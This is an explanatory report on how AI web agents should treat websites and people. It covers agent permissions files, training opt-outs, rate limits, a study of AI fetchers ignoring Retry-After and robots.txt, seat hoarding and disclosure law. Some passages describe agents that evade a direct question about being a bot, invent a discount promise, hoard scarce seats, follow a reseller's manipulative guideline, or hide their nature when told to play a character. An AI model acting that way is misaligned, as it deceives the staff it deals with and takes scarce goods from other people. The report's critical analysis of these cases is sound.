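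Action guidelines cover behaviour that a site can't tie to a single button. They are written in ordinary language and labelled with terms such as MUST or SHOULD NOT. One example is for agents to end their username with "_bot" when they create an account. Another forbids agents from messaging users directly but allows them to message the site's administrators.

The file can also list APIs, which are interfaces that programs can use without going through web pages. Agents should prefer APIs where they exist, because they are more reliable and easier to audit.

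The rail company could adapt the examples as follows:

| Rule for the ticket agent | Kind | How the agent's software applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Click "Hold seat" at most twice an hour | Resource rule | Counts the clicks and blocks the third |
| Ask a person before clicking "Pay" | Resource rule | Pauses until the user confirms |
| Do not hold seats only to compare fares | Action guideline | Adds the sentence to the model's instructions |
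| Use the timetable API for train times | API reference | Tries the API before opening the page |

Most agents control a browser through a separate program called a driver, which can enforce the first two rules without relying on the model. In Marro and colleagues' design, the driver checks the file before it carries out a click, so a forbidden click never reaches the website. They built a Python library for this, and a tool that writes the file from a site owner's instructions, such as "don't let agents register an account".

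A driver can easily count its own clicks but not those of other drivers, so three copies of the ticket agent could hold six seats in an hour unless their operator combined the counts. A rule also stops working if the company redesigns the page and the selector no longer matches the button. Marro and colleagues suggest that sites could regenerate the file automatically whenever they update their pages.

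Action guidelines are riskier because the model has to interpret them, and nothing guarantees that it will comply. A dishonest ticket reseller could write a guideline that agents MUST choose the most expensive fare. Marro and colleagues therefore want agents to treat the file as untrusted text, like anything else on a website. A guideline can reasonably limit what the agent does on the site, but it shouldn't change the task the user gave it.

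The proposal leaves enforcement to each site. Marro and colleagues expect it to suit shops, booking services and public offices, which benefit when an agent completes a task. They think it would be less suitable for sites that rely on advertising, since even an agent that follows the rules doesn't look at adverts. Their two prototypes show that the file is practical to write and read, but its usefulness depends on whether the makers of popular agent software adopt it.

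### Preferences about AI training and other later uses

The IETF's AI Preferences working group is working on how sites can tell AI companies what they may do with content. It has two main drafts, both from August 2026. *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines the categories of use, and *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) describes how to attach a preference to a page. To refuse AI training, the rail company could send "Content-Usage: train-ai=n" as a header with its timetable, or put the same line in robots.txt.

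Neither draft is a finished standard. Keller and Thomson's carries a warning that it does not reflect the group's consensus. Members have found it especially hard to agree on inference, when a trained model uses a page, for instance to answer a question. Some argued that publishers want to control such uses because new business models will depend on them. Open Future (2026) describes the two sides' positions as irreconcilable and reports that the editors kept a broad category for inference in the draft anyway. By April 2026 the group had moved from categories based on technical methods to ones based on purpose, according to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-aipref-01* (2026).

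Four large companies have since gone ahead with a narrower signal. On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced support for a proposal by Kevin Kelley of Anthropic, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. It uses ordinary robots.txt groups, but the User-agent line names a purpose instead of a client:

```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

The IETF lists this as an individual's draft, not the working group's. Cooper (2026) complains in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that the announcements and much of the coverage left out how the signal relates to the ongoing standards work.

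The companies are also moving at different speeds. Anthropic says it began recognising the signal on the day of the announcement and is extending recognition to all its services. Microsoft will follow the signal from 1 February 2027, and Google plans to do so early that year (Kessler, 2026, *One robots.txt line, four AI companies*). OpenAI promises to do so only "in the coming months", in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*.

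Several details could catch the rail company out:

- An asterisk group does not count as a refusal of training. As Kessler points out, a site that has disallowed every crawler for years has expressed no preference under this draft.
- A rule for a named crawler can override the shared signal. If the company's file has an old group that allows ClaudeBot, Anthropic's training crawler, Anthropic will follow that group.
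- At Google, the signal can also remove a site from answers in the Gemini app, unless the site has a separate rule for the name Google-Extended. That name covers training as well, so the company might have to accept training by Google to stay in Gemini's answers.
- Microsoft will stop treating two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as AI controls on 1 March 2027, as Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports.

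The signal has no effect on the ticket agent, because "training" here means changing a generative model's learned parameters, so an assistant can still read the timetable to answer a question. A site that also wants to refuse this can use Cloudflare's own robots.txt signals, which have separate settings for search, AI input and AI training. For now, a company that wants every AI operator to understand its preferences may have to state them in several formats.

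### Checking the site's logs

To find out whether a client followed robots.txt, the rail company needs its server logs and dated copies of the file. It can then check a visit in five steps:

1. Establish who made the request. A valid signature is the best evidence. Otherwise, the company can compare the IP address with the operator's published list. OpenAI has a separate list for each bot, while Anthropic's does not distinguish between its bots, according to PPC Land.
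2. See when the client last fetched robots.txt. OpenAI may add a marker to the User-Agent string for these requests, which helps if the logs leave out paths.
3. Find the version of the file that the client should have been using, with an allowance of about a day for stored copies.
4. Pick the right group and apply the longest-match rule to each path.
5. Compare the result with the operator's published policy.

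Suppose the company disallows the seat page for both fetchers at noon on Monday. A visit from Claude-User at three that afternoon would be weak evidence that Anthropic broke its commitment, because Anthropic may still have the old file. A visit from Claude-User on Wednesday would appear to break that commitment. A visit from ChatGPT-User on Wednesday would go against the company's wishes but not OpenAI's policy.

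The company should also make sure its firewall doesn't block robots.txt. Anthropic warns that blocking its IP addresses prevents its bots from reading the file. Under RFC 9309, a crawler that receives a 403 error when it requests robots.txt may act as if the site had no rules.

A site's robots.txt file and its firewall can also contradict each other, for instance when the file allows a bot that the firewall blocks. PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Cloudflare launched a feature that rewrites a site's robots.txt to match its firewall settings.

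Logs work poorly for checking agents that look like ordinary browsers, because a site can't tell whether an agent followed the rules for agents if it mistakes the agent for a person. In a test for *FP-Agent* (2026), Cloudflare's bot detection recognised only one of seven AI browsing agents.

Logs also don't show what happens to a page after it leaves the server. If a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both training and search, so it could train on a page without GPTBot appearing in the log. If the site disallows GPTBot, it can confirm from its logs that GPTBot didn't visit, but it has to trust OpenAI not to train on the pages OAI-SearchBot collected. Cloudflare's *Say it once* (2026) criticises crawlers that combine search, agent use and training under one name, because a site can't easily allow one purpose and refuse another. Separate crawlers would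 make the operator's intentions clearer but wouldn't prove how it used the pages.

### What the operator can show

A site's logs contain the requests an agent made but not those it held back. Only the agent's operator can show that the agent was about to open a payment page, found a rule against it and stopped. To show this, the operator needs to record which version of the site's rules the agent read and when, which rule it applied, what the driver blocked, and when the user confirmed an action.

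If the rail company complains that the ticket agent held three seats in an hour when the limit was two, both sides can compare the driver's count with the server's. They may find that two copies of the agent were running, each within its own limit. If each running copy included its own identifier in its signed requests, both sides could see which copy held which seat.

The operator could still falsify its own records, so they are most convincing where they match the site's. The default settings of its software are also useful evidence. Marro and colleagues hope that common agent software will check the permissions file unless someone deliberately turns the check off. If it does, an operator whose agent ignored the file would have difficulty claiming this was an oversight.

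## Slowing down and giving way

An agent can follow every rule in a site's permissions file and still get in other visitors' way. It may request pages faster than the server can supply them, or take the last cheap seat a second after the rail company releases it. Few sites have rules about who should give way when an agent and a person want the same thing at the same time. Aviation has had such rules for decades, and US regulators are now deciding how to apply them to aircraft with no pilot on board.

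### Right of way between aircraft

The US regulation *§ 91.113 Right-of-way rules* (eCFR) requires every pilot to watch for other aircraft whenever the weather allows, so as to "see and avoid" them. A pilot who must give way may not pass over, under or ahead of the other aircraft unless well clear of it.

Priority depends largely on how easily each aircraft can get out of the way. An aircraft in distress has priority over all others. A balloon can barely steer, so it has priority over every other category in normal flight, and gliders have priority over powered aircraft. When two aircraft of the same category converge, the one on the right goes first, and a pilot who overtakes must keep clear. Landing aircraft also have priority, but a pilot may not use that priority to force another aircraft off the runway just after it has landed.

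These rules assume a pilot who can look out of the window. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a new set, Part 108, for drones of up to 1,320 pounds that fly beyond their operator's sight. According to FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), such a drone would have priority over a crewed aircraft unless the crewed aircraft was:

- broadcasting its position with ADS-B Out or an approved alternative
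- in Class B or C airspace, around the busier airports
- taking off or landing at an airport or heliport
- over the most densely populated areas

Under the FAA's proposed drone rule, the pilot of a crop-sprayer with no transmitter would have to give way to a delivery drone over open farmland. According to AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*, the agency considered requiring ADS-B Out for all crewed flights below 500 feet, but decided that this would cost pilots too much. It plans instead to set requirements for a cheap portable transmitter that pilots could carry solely to keep their priority over drones.

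The pilots' association AOPA (2025) objects to this in its comments on the proposal. It points out that many drones can stop and hover, so under the existing principle they should give way. It also doubts that pilots could give way if they tried. A 2017 study at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University modelled the probability that pilots near airports would spot a small drone, and found it was far below 50 percent in every case and well under 10 percent for drones like those that hobbyists fly. Transmitters can also fail, and terrain can block their signals at low altitude. AOPA says more than 17,000 US aircraft cannot carry ADS-B Out because they have no electrical system. It wants drones to detect every aircraft in all airspace, and wants drone operators to pay for this because they are the newcomers.

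Some drone makers reply that detecting silent aircraft is an unrealistic technical burden, and that more crewed aircraft should broadcast their position. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, two analysts at CSIS, a Washington think tank, recommend requiring detection equipment wherever a drone has a meaningful chance of meeting a silent aircraft, and encouraging pilots to carry transmitters as well. They also criticise the use of population density, which affects how much harm a falling drone could do but is a poor guide to whether it will meet another aircraft. Combining detection equipment with transmitters seems the safest of these options, because a collision would then usually require two separate failures.

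More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal discussed right of way, and in January 2026 the FAA reopened comments on the subject for another 14 days. In February, GAO reported that the FAA had not identified further steps towards two-way communication between drones and other aircraft. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final rule had been under White House review since 10 July and was still there on 3 December. The legal deadline for issuing it is 7 December.

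### Must people make themselves visible?

In much of the country, Part 108 would make a pilot's priority depend on whether the pilot carries a transmitter. A similar choice arises online, because an agent cannot see a website's other visitors. When the ticket agent loads the timetable, the page doesn't show that 300 people are loading it too. Only the site's operator can observe both the agent and the people, and often can't tell them apart.

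A site could ask people to prove that they are people and then serve them first. This would burden people who were there before agents and gain nothing from them. Anyone who could not supply the proof would also lose priority, and Part 108 would create a similar problem for a pilot whose aircraft has no electrical system.

Alternatively, agents can assume that people are always present, keep their own demands low, and back off whenever the site signals them to. People then don't have to do anything, but this works only if agents recognise the signal and comply with it.

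### Status codes, Retry-After and crawl delays

A site can ask a client to slow down by sending a 429 response, which means that the client has made too many requests. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) gives the example of a site that allows each logged-in user 50 requests an hour and asks anyone who exceeds the limit to try again in 3,600 seconds. A site can also send a 503 response, which means that the whole site is temporarily unavailable, perhaps because it is overloaded. A client may receive a 503 even if it has done nothing wrong.

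A site can include a Retry-After header in either response to specify how long to wait. It can give a number of seconds or an exact date and time, according to http.dev's *Retry-After*.

The third way is the Crawl-delay line in robots.txt, which sets the wait between requests in advance. With a delay of ten seconds, a crawler could still fetch 8,640 pages a day. A ticket agent that needed twelve pages would take nearly two minutes, which few users would mind if the agent worked in the background.

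Clients may ignore all of these. Even browsers may not act on Retry-After. In *Retry-After sent with HTTP 503 response is ignored*, boozai asked the developers of an early version of Firefox to support the header after a 503, and the request was still open some twenty years later. This rarely matters with people, who read the error message and do something else, but a program can keep resending its request for hours.

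A considerate agent would handle a refusal roughly like this:

1. If the response includes Retry-After, wait at least that long before requesting anything else from the site.
2. If it doesn't, wait a random time of up to two seconds, then up to four, eight and so on, to a maximum of perhaps five minutes. Engineers call this exponential backoff.
3. After a few failures, stop and tell the user.

Randomizing the wait before a retry keeps clients from all returning at once. If a site refuses a thousand agents at nine o'clock and each waits exactly ten seconds, the site will receive another thousand requests at ten seconds past nine. For the same reason, an agent should add a little random time to the delay specified by Retry-After.

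### How AI search services respond

Chen and colleagues tested how the fetchers behind AI search services respond to these signals. They set up two websites, one behind Cloudflare's network and one connected directly to the internet, and filled them with invented pages, each containing codes that nobody could guess. The researchers gave a service the address of a page and asked it to quote a code, so a correct answer proved that the service had read the page. The server's log recorded how many requests the question caused.

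The runs started between 15 September and 10 November 2026, and each condition was normally tested at least three times. The main tests used the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Google's tool behaved too erratically on the test sites for most comparisons.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers made a median of one request per question. The six that xAI's typically made overlapped in time, so most of them cannot have been retries after a failure. The researchers then made their servers return errors, some of them with a Retry-After of ten seconds:

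| What the site returned | OpenAI's requests | Anthropic's requests | xAI's requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 503, with a ten-second Retry-After | 3–4 | 1 | 5–7 |
| 429, with a ten-second Retry-After | 1 | 1 | 5–7 |
| 500, a server error | 3–4 | 1 | 5–7 |
| 404, page missing | 1 | 1 | 4–7 |
| An endless chain of redirects | 2 | 10 | 57–77 |

Elsewhere the paper gives higher maximums for two of these: eight requests from OpenAI after a 500 and fourteen from xAI after a 403 or 404.

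No service waited the ten seconds specified in the header and then tried again. OpenAI's fetcher retried too soon after a 503 and did not retry after a 429. Anthropic's fetcher did not retry after either error. A client that does not retry adds no load to the site, though the user may get no answer. xAI sent its usual burst of requests whatever the site returned.

Chen and colleagues conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honour robots.txt, but their test allowed every client to fetch every page, so no fetcher could have broken a ban. In the logs, Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9 percent of its page requests, while OpenAI's never requested it. The finding about OpenAI is therefore fairly strong, since a fetcher that never reads the file can't follow its rules. The researchers could not attribute any request for the file to xAI, but they could easily have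 missed one, because xAI's fetcher looks like a browser and they had no way to tag the address of robots.txt.

Anthropic's fetcher kept its copy of robots.txt for 60 to 70 minutes. If the rail company adds a rule at noon, Claude-User should have it soon after one o'clock, well within the 24 hours the standard allows.

### Stored copies reduce the load

All three services share stored pages between customers, which spares the site some requests. Among the consumer apps, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Le Chat shared stored pages in every trial, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched the page again each time.

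To measure how out of date this makes answers, Chen and colleagues queried the services every 45 minutes for about three days, asking for numbers that constantly rise, such as the latest item number on the Hacker News forum. On most of these pages, OpenAI's answers were typically about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven. Google's were nearly always current.

A site can use the Cache-Control header to state how long clients may reuse a page, but the services largely ignored this too. From 17 October, Anthropic fetched a page afresh for each question if the researchers had marked it "no-store", which forbids keeping a copy. It still reused pages with other restrictions. None of the three checked with the server whether a page had changed since the last visit, a small request that avoids resending an unchanged page. They either reused the old copy or downloaded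 the whole page again.

The services also stored errors. After the researchers repaired a broken page, Anthropic's service kept reporting the error for as long as they kept checking, up to about eleven hours. OpenAI's service sent no new request for about 25 minutes, and in 70 percent of later trials it fetched the repaired page but still reported the old error. xAI's service soon detected that a 503 or 403 error had ended, but not a 404.

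This makes the 503 a risky way for the rail company to ask for less traffic. Suppose its timetable returns a 503 for ten seconds during the Friday rush. Some assistants will retry too early and add to the rush, while others may tell travellers that the page is down until the evening.

The study used new test sites, and the services may treat an established railway's site differently. The results for Anthropic changed partway through, so other results may have changed since. The study tested fetchers that read pages to answer questions, but not browser agents, which also load images and scripts and could put more load on a site for each page they open.

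### A small site in a busy minute

Suppose a small railway's server can answer 20 requests a second, and people normally use eight, leaving 12 to spare. When a strike begins, travellers ask AI assistants 1,200 questions about different journeys in one minute, or 20 a second. The server refuses any requests it cannot handle, whether they come from people or AI assistants.

If assistants make one request per question and never retry, the server receives 28 requests a second and answers 71 percent of them. With six requests per question, it receives 128 a second and answers 16 percent.

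Retrying at once makes this worse. Suppose an assistant retries each refused request up to three more times. If the server refuses a fraction f of everything it receives, each original request turns into 1 + f + f² + f³ attempts on average. The total load per second is then:

total = 8 + (original automated requests) × (1 + f + f² + f³), where f = 1 − 20/total

Solving this for 20 and for 120 original automated requests a second gives the middle row of the table. In the last row, the assistants back off enough to use only the spare capacity.

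| What assistants do when refused | One request per question | Six requests per question |
|---|---|---|
| Give up | 71% of people's requests succeed | 16% succeed |
| Retry at once, up to three times | 38% succeed | 4% succeed |
| Wait for spare capacity | All succeed, and the last question takes until 100 seconds after the start | All succeed, and the last question takes until ten minutes after the start |

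Backing off protects people completely in both columns, but the assistants' own users wait six times as long when the assistants send six requests where one would do. If all 1,200 questions concerned the same page, a service that shared its stored copy might need to fetch the page only once. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which one question could trigger 10 to 40 fetches, more than in this example.

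### What heavy crawling has cost

Wikipedia has had this problem on a much larger scale. Chen and colleagues report that the Wikimedia Foundation found bots made about 35 percent of its page views but more than 65 percent of the requests that used the most resources. People mostly read the same popular articles, which Wikimedia keeps in regional data centres near its readers. Crawlers also request articles that hardly anyone opens, and each of those requests uses more resources because it has to travel to a main data centre.

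When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a long video of a 1980 presidential debate, and for about an hour some of Wikimedia's connections filled up and pages loaded slowly. The Wikimedia Foundation explained in April 2025 that it could normally absorb such a surge, but automated downloads of images and video had already raised its everyday traffic. So a crawler that causes no visible failure on its own can still slow a site for people, by using up the spare capacity the site keeps for busy days.

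Sites that host open-source software have had similar trouble and have less money to cover the costs. Read the Docs, which publishes documentation for open-source projects, reported in July 2024 that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes of compressed pages in May, which cost more than $5,000 in bandwidth. A fault made the crawler download the same files repeatedly, and it never checked whether they had changed. When Read the Docs blocked AI crawlers, its daily traffic fell by about three quarters.

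These figures come from the organisations that paid the bills, and they mainly concern crawlers that collect pages in bulk, so they are weak evidence about an agent that visits one site for one user. But the strain on a site depends on total traffic, and a million well-behaved agents could strain it as much as one badly behaved crawler. A US court gave weight to this kind of cumulative load in *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* in 2000.

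### Limits that a site can enforce

A site can limit clients that don't slow down voluntarily by counting their requests and refusing the excess. A common method gives each client an allowance of, say, ten requests, which refills at one per second. The ticket agent could then load several pages quickly before slowing down, while a client that tried to send six requests every second would soon use up its allowance.

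It is difficult to decide what counts as one client. In Chen and colleagues' logs, xAI's fetcher made 8,286 requests from 7,774 different addresses, so a limit for each address would almost never have stopped it. A stricter limit would instead restrict people who share an address, such as passengers on station wifi. If agents sign their requests, the rail company can set a limit for each operator, though a large operator's customers would then compete for one allowance. Limits for each running agent would be fairer if users could not get a larger allowance by starting more copies.

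Chen and colleagues suggest a new header in which a client marks each request as essential to the answer or exploratory. An overloaded site could then serve the essential requests first. However, operators would have a reason to mark everything essential, so a site would probably need to cap the number of essential requests from each operator.

### Seats, appointments and other scarce goods

A ticket-buying agent can respect all these limits and still leave other people without seats. Suppose the rail company releases 40 seats at €29 at eight in the morning. An agent that sends a single request at exactly eight stays within the limits, but if 40 users have such agents, the seats may be gone before anyone else can type in a destination. The same could happen with doctor's appointments or driving test slots.

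Holding seats to compare fares causes a related problem. Six 15-minute holds take 90 seat-minutes off sale and cost the agent's user nothing. Holding one seat for five minutes would usually work just as well. The company can shorten its holds, allow only one at a time, or ask for a small deposit that it refunds when the user buys a ticket.

Quotas limit how much each customer can take. They need to apply to the user, because a limit of two tickets per agent would encourage people to run more agents. A limit per account has the same weakness if accounts are free. Printing the passenger's name on the ticket makes hoarding for resale much less attractive, but it doesn't slow down an agent that buys a seat its own user wants.

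Queues usually serve whoever arrives first, which rewards the fastest software. Some ticket sellers avoid this with an online waiting room. Everyone who arrives before the sale opens gets a random place in line, so an agent gains nothing by being a few milliseconds early, though it can still improve its chances by joining several times.

A lottery removes any advantage from being fast. The company could accept requests for the 40 seats until noon and then draw the winners. If 200 people enter once each, everyone has a 20 percent chance. But if 20 of them have agents that submit ten entries each, the total rises to 380. A person with one entry then has about a 10.5 percent chance, while someone with ten has about a two in three chance of winning at least one seat. Like a quota, a lottery therefore depends on the company's ability to tell when multiple entries come from the same user.

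Some people would object to making agents give way here at all. Each agent acts for a person who also wants to get to Paris, and who may be using it because of a disability or because they are at work at eight in the morning. A rule that put every agent behind every human visitor would penalize those users for needing help. But if agents keep their advantage in speed, everyone else will have to use an agent too or miss out.

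Under the older aviation principle, whoever can manoeuvre most easily gives way. This is a reasonable rule for agents because waiting is easy for them. An agent can enter a draw at any time before noon and check the result later, with almost no inconvenience to its user. Asking agents to give up their speed would leave their users with the same chance as anybody else, whereas a ban on agents would take that chance away.

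### The BOTS Act

The main US law on automated ticket buying is the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act. It forbids getting around a security measure or other technical control that a ticket seller uses to enforce purchase limits or the order of sale. It also forbids people to sell tickets bought this way if they took part in the purchase or knew or should have known about it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states can enforce the law.

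Despite its name, the Act does not forbid bots. An agent that bought two concert tickets under a limit of two, without bypassing any controls, would not break it, but a person who evaded the limit by hand could. The Act lets sellers set the limits, so human buyers get priority only if a seller's rules give it to them.

The FTC brought its first cases in January 2021, against three ticket brokers in New York. The settlements set penalties of about $31 million, but the brokers had to pay only $3.7 million because they could not afford the rest. In August 2025 the FTC sued another broker, Key Investment Group, alleging that it had used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert, where the limit was six. That averages fewer than six tickets per account, so a seller that checked each account separately might not have noticed.

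The Act applies to concerts, sports and similar public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. It does not cover medical appointments or train tickets, so it would not apply to the ticket from Lyon to Paris even if the journey were in the United States. EU consumer law has a comparable ban, but it concerns traders who resell event tickets after using automated means to get around purchase limits. The rail company would have to rely mainly on its own quotas and terms of sale for its €29 seats.

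## Telling people that they are dealing with an agent

Purchase limits and queues protect travellers who never interact with the agent. But the agent may also write or speak to people directly, for example to ask the rail company's staff to change a booking, and those people may not realise they are dealing with software. The UK's AI Security Institute surveyed 503 people in Britain for *RealityTest* (2026), and 62.6 percent recalled being unsure whether they were dealing with a person or an AI. Most of the situations they described involved customer service.

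Disclosure means telling a person that they are dealing with an AI system. The laws that require it differ on who must disclose, whom they must tell, and whether they must volunteer the information or only answer truthfully when asked.

### California's 2019 bot law

California passed the best-known early law mainly because bots were deceiving voters and shoppers. The Association of Business Trial Lawyers (2019) notes that the legislature's analysis cited more than 131,000 Twitter messages by Russian agents.

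The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot online with the intent to mislead someone in California about the bot's artificial identity. The prohibition applies only if the purpose is also to deceive that person about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that the bot is a bot is not liable.

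Suppose the rail company were in California and the ticket agent, calling itself Claire, asked the help chat which trains carry bicycles. The agent would be hiding what it is, but its question would be genuine, so the law probably wouldn't apply. It might apply if the agent invented a promise of a €20 discount to get a cheaper ticket. Even then, a prosecutor would have to prove that a person intended the deception, which would be difficult if the model made up the lie and neither the user nor the operator knew.

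Members of the public cannot sue under this law. According to the law firm Perkins Coie (2019), the state's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 for each violation.

### The failed AB 410 and the newer state laws

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have dropped the requirement of intent. Anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to make sure it identified itself as a bot in its first message, answered truthfully when asked about its identity, and never tried to mislead people about it. The bill covered any account or application that a reasonable person could mistake for a human, and set a penalty of $1,000 per violation. It would have applied to the agent's question about bicycles. LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) shows that the Assembly passed the bill by 77 votes to 2 in June 2025, but a Senate committee held it back that August and it went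 no further.

California's governor later signed a more limited measure, AB 1609, on 28 September 2026. It applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These businesses must tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot and let them ask for a human during business hours, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Focal News' *California's 2027 Law Blitz* (2026) lists it among the laws that take effect in 2027.

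Other states already have broader duties than California's. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) compares several of them. The table below also shows how each duty would probably apply if the ticket agent wrote to a rail company's staff in that state.

| Law in force | When someone must disclose | Would it cover the ticket agent? |
|---|---|---|
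| California, 2019 | When they would otherwise be using a bot to deceive someone about a sale or a vote | Only if it also deceived staff about the content of its message |
| Maine, 2025 | When a reasonable consumer could mistake a business's chatbot for a person | No, because the employee is not a consumer |
| New Jersey | At the start of any bot's conversation about the sale or advertising of merchandise or real estate | Possibly, if a ticket counts as merchandise |
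| Utah, as amended in 2025 | When a consumer clearly asks a seller's AI, or at the start of high-risk professional services | No, because the agent is not the seller |

The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) applies when a chatbot may mislead a reasonable consumer, regardless of intent, and covers both text and speech. Wiley's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* explains that in Utah, a company can avoid penalties for failing to answer a customer's question if its AI goes beyond the required disclosure and says what it is at the outset and throughout the conversation.

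Colorado's 2024 AI Act never took effect, although some older comparisons include the state. Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that Colorado repealed the act in May 2026, weeks before it was due to start. Its replacement begins in January 2027 and covers automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and insurance. Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, and all the laws require disclosure, but Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) note in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* that every law except Hawaii's exempts bots used for business purposes.

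Most of these laws were written to protect customers from a company's bot. The ticket agent, however, works for the customer, and the person it might mislead is the company's employee.

### Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act

The European Union's rule covers both directions. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. A provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. The ticket agent's provider would usually be the operator. The user who wants to go to Paris has no duty under Article 50(1).

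The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, explain how to apply the article. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

In paragraph 31, the European Commission says it wants agents, including those that make bookings, negotiate contracts and buy things, to disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". Operators often can't predict when their agents will come across a person, in which case they should design them to disclose what they are wherever such contact is reasonably likely. Most agents in the AI Agent Index had no published commitment of this kind.

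The requirement to say whom the agent acts for goes further than Article 50(1), which covers only disclosure that the system is an AI. A court might not accept this additional requirement. Paragraph 31 also doesn't specify whether the agent must give a name or can just say "a customer". A name would reveal more than an employee needs to answer a question about bicycles, but the employee would need one anyway to change a booking.

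Users cannot easily waive the disclosure duty on other people's behalf. The Commission holds providers responsible for keeping people informed throughout a system's life, whoever is using it. An operator that lets users switch off disclosure with a sentence in their instructions therefore takes a considerable risk. The duty also applies to people who release an agent as open-source software, but not to those who publish only a component, such as a model or a tool.

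### The "obvious" exception

A provider does not have to tell people that they are interacting with an AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, given the audience and the circumstances. The Commission limits this exception to cases that leave almost no doubt. It isn't enough that most people know chatbots exist, because they may still fail to recognise one.

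A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, as does a computer-controlled character in a single-player video game, but a help-desk chatbot does not. The ticket agent has an even weaker case, since an employee answering a customer chat generally expects to be talking to a customer. This could change if most customers used agents, but a human-sounding message would still leave some doubt.

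### Formats that are not enough

A provider may choose how to tell people that they are dealing with an agent, as long as they can easily notice and understand the message by first contact. One prominent notice at the start is usually enough. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as conversations with children, financial advice and complaint handling. An agent must also say what it is whenever someone asks or seems confused about it.

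The Commission considers several common formats insufficient on their own:

- a statement in the terms and conditions, in documentation or behind a link
- a watermark or metadata that the person cannot perceive
- a vague word such as "assistant"
- a general notice that a website's services use AI
- a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs", the abbreviation for large language models

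A provider that fails to comply with the disclosure duty faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. With a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €60 million. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two amounts, so a start-up with a turnover of €4 million could pay at most €120,000. National authorities enforce the duty, along with the Commission's AI Office for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Anyone who suspects a violation, including the employee in the help chat, can complain.

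### Requests that no person reads

Article 50(1) protects people, so it doesn't require an agent to identify itself to a website. The Commission excludes calls between machines whose output isn't meant to reach a person. When the ticket agent opens the timetable, chooses a seat and pays, only software responds. The agent could pass for an ordinary Chrome browser on those pages without breaching the article, provided it disclosed what it was once it reached an employee. California's 2019 law has the same gap because it covers only communication with "another person".

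Identifying an agent to the site also doesn't satisfy the duty to tell people they are dealing with one. A signed request identifies the operator to the rail company's server, but the employee in the chat doesn't see the signature. The company could use the signature to show staff an "AI agent" badge, which would help, but an operator couldn't count on every site to do this and would still need to disclose the agent in the conversation itself.

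Sometimes an agent can't tell whether a person or a program will receive its message. A refund form, for example, may go to a program, to an employee, or to a program that passes difficult cases to an employee. Since a person may well read the form and reply, the safest course is to put the disclosure in the first line of the comments box.

### An email, a phone call and a support chat

Suppose the agent has bought the Friday morning ticket for its user, Claire Martin, who now needs to travel in the afternoon. The agent contacts the rail company in three ways.

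The email begins, "This message was written and sent by an AI agent acting for Claire Martin," and then asks for the change. This satisfies the guidelines because the label is at the top and identifies the person the agent acts for. The same sentence in small print below the signature would be much easier to miss. If Claire had read the agent's draft, approved it and sent it herself, the email would have needed no label, because she would be the one communicating with the company. But the possibility of human review doesn't remove the duty, so an agent that sends its drafts after ten minutes unless Claire objects should still label them.

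Suppose an agent phones a business, plays a short electronic tone and says, "Hello, I'm calling about a booking for Friday." This isn't enough, because the Commission accepts tones as a supplement but wants a spoken disclosure at the beginning. The agent could say, "Hello, I'm an AI agent calling for Claire Martin." If the employee transfers the call, the agent has to repeat this to the next person, because the duty applies to each person's first contact with the system.

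In the rail company's support chat, the agent writes, "Hi, I'm Claire's travel assistant." This doesn't count as disclosure, because it could also describe a human secretary. When the employee asks whether it is a bot, the agent replies that it is here to help with Claire's booking. This failure is more serious, because the agent evades a direct question. The agent should have identified itself as an AI in its first message, even if the company's own chatbot answered first, since chatbots often hand customers over to an employee.

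None of these messages would break California's 2019 law, because what they say about the booking is true.

### Whether models say they are AI when asked

An operator might rely on the model to answer honestly if someone asks whether it is an AI. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure By Design*, argue that developers should build this behaviour into the model itself. The company that deploys a model may leave out an on-screen label, and a phone call has no screen. Their proposal would still let a model play a role, such as a maths tutor, but not say that it is human.

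They tested models in 7,000 text and 42,000 voice interactions under different instructions and found them far from this standard. Models often disclosed that they were AI when their instructions described them simply as helpful assistants. They disclosed this much less often when told to play a character, such as a woman called Jane, and hardly ever when told not to.

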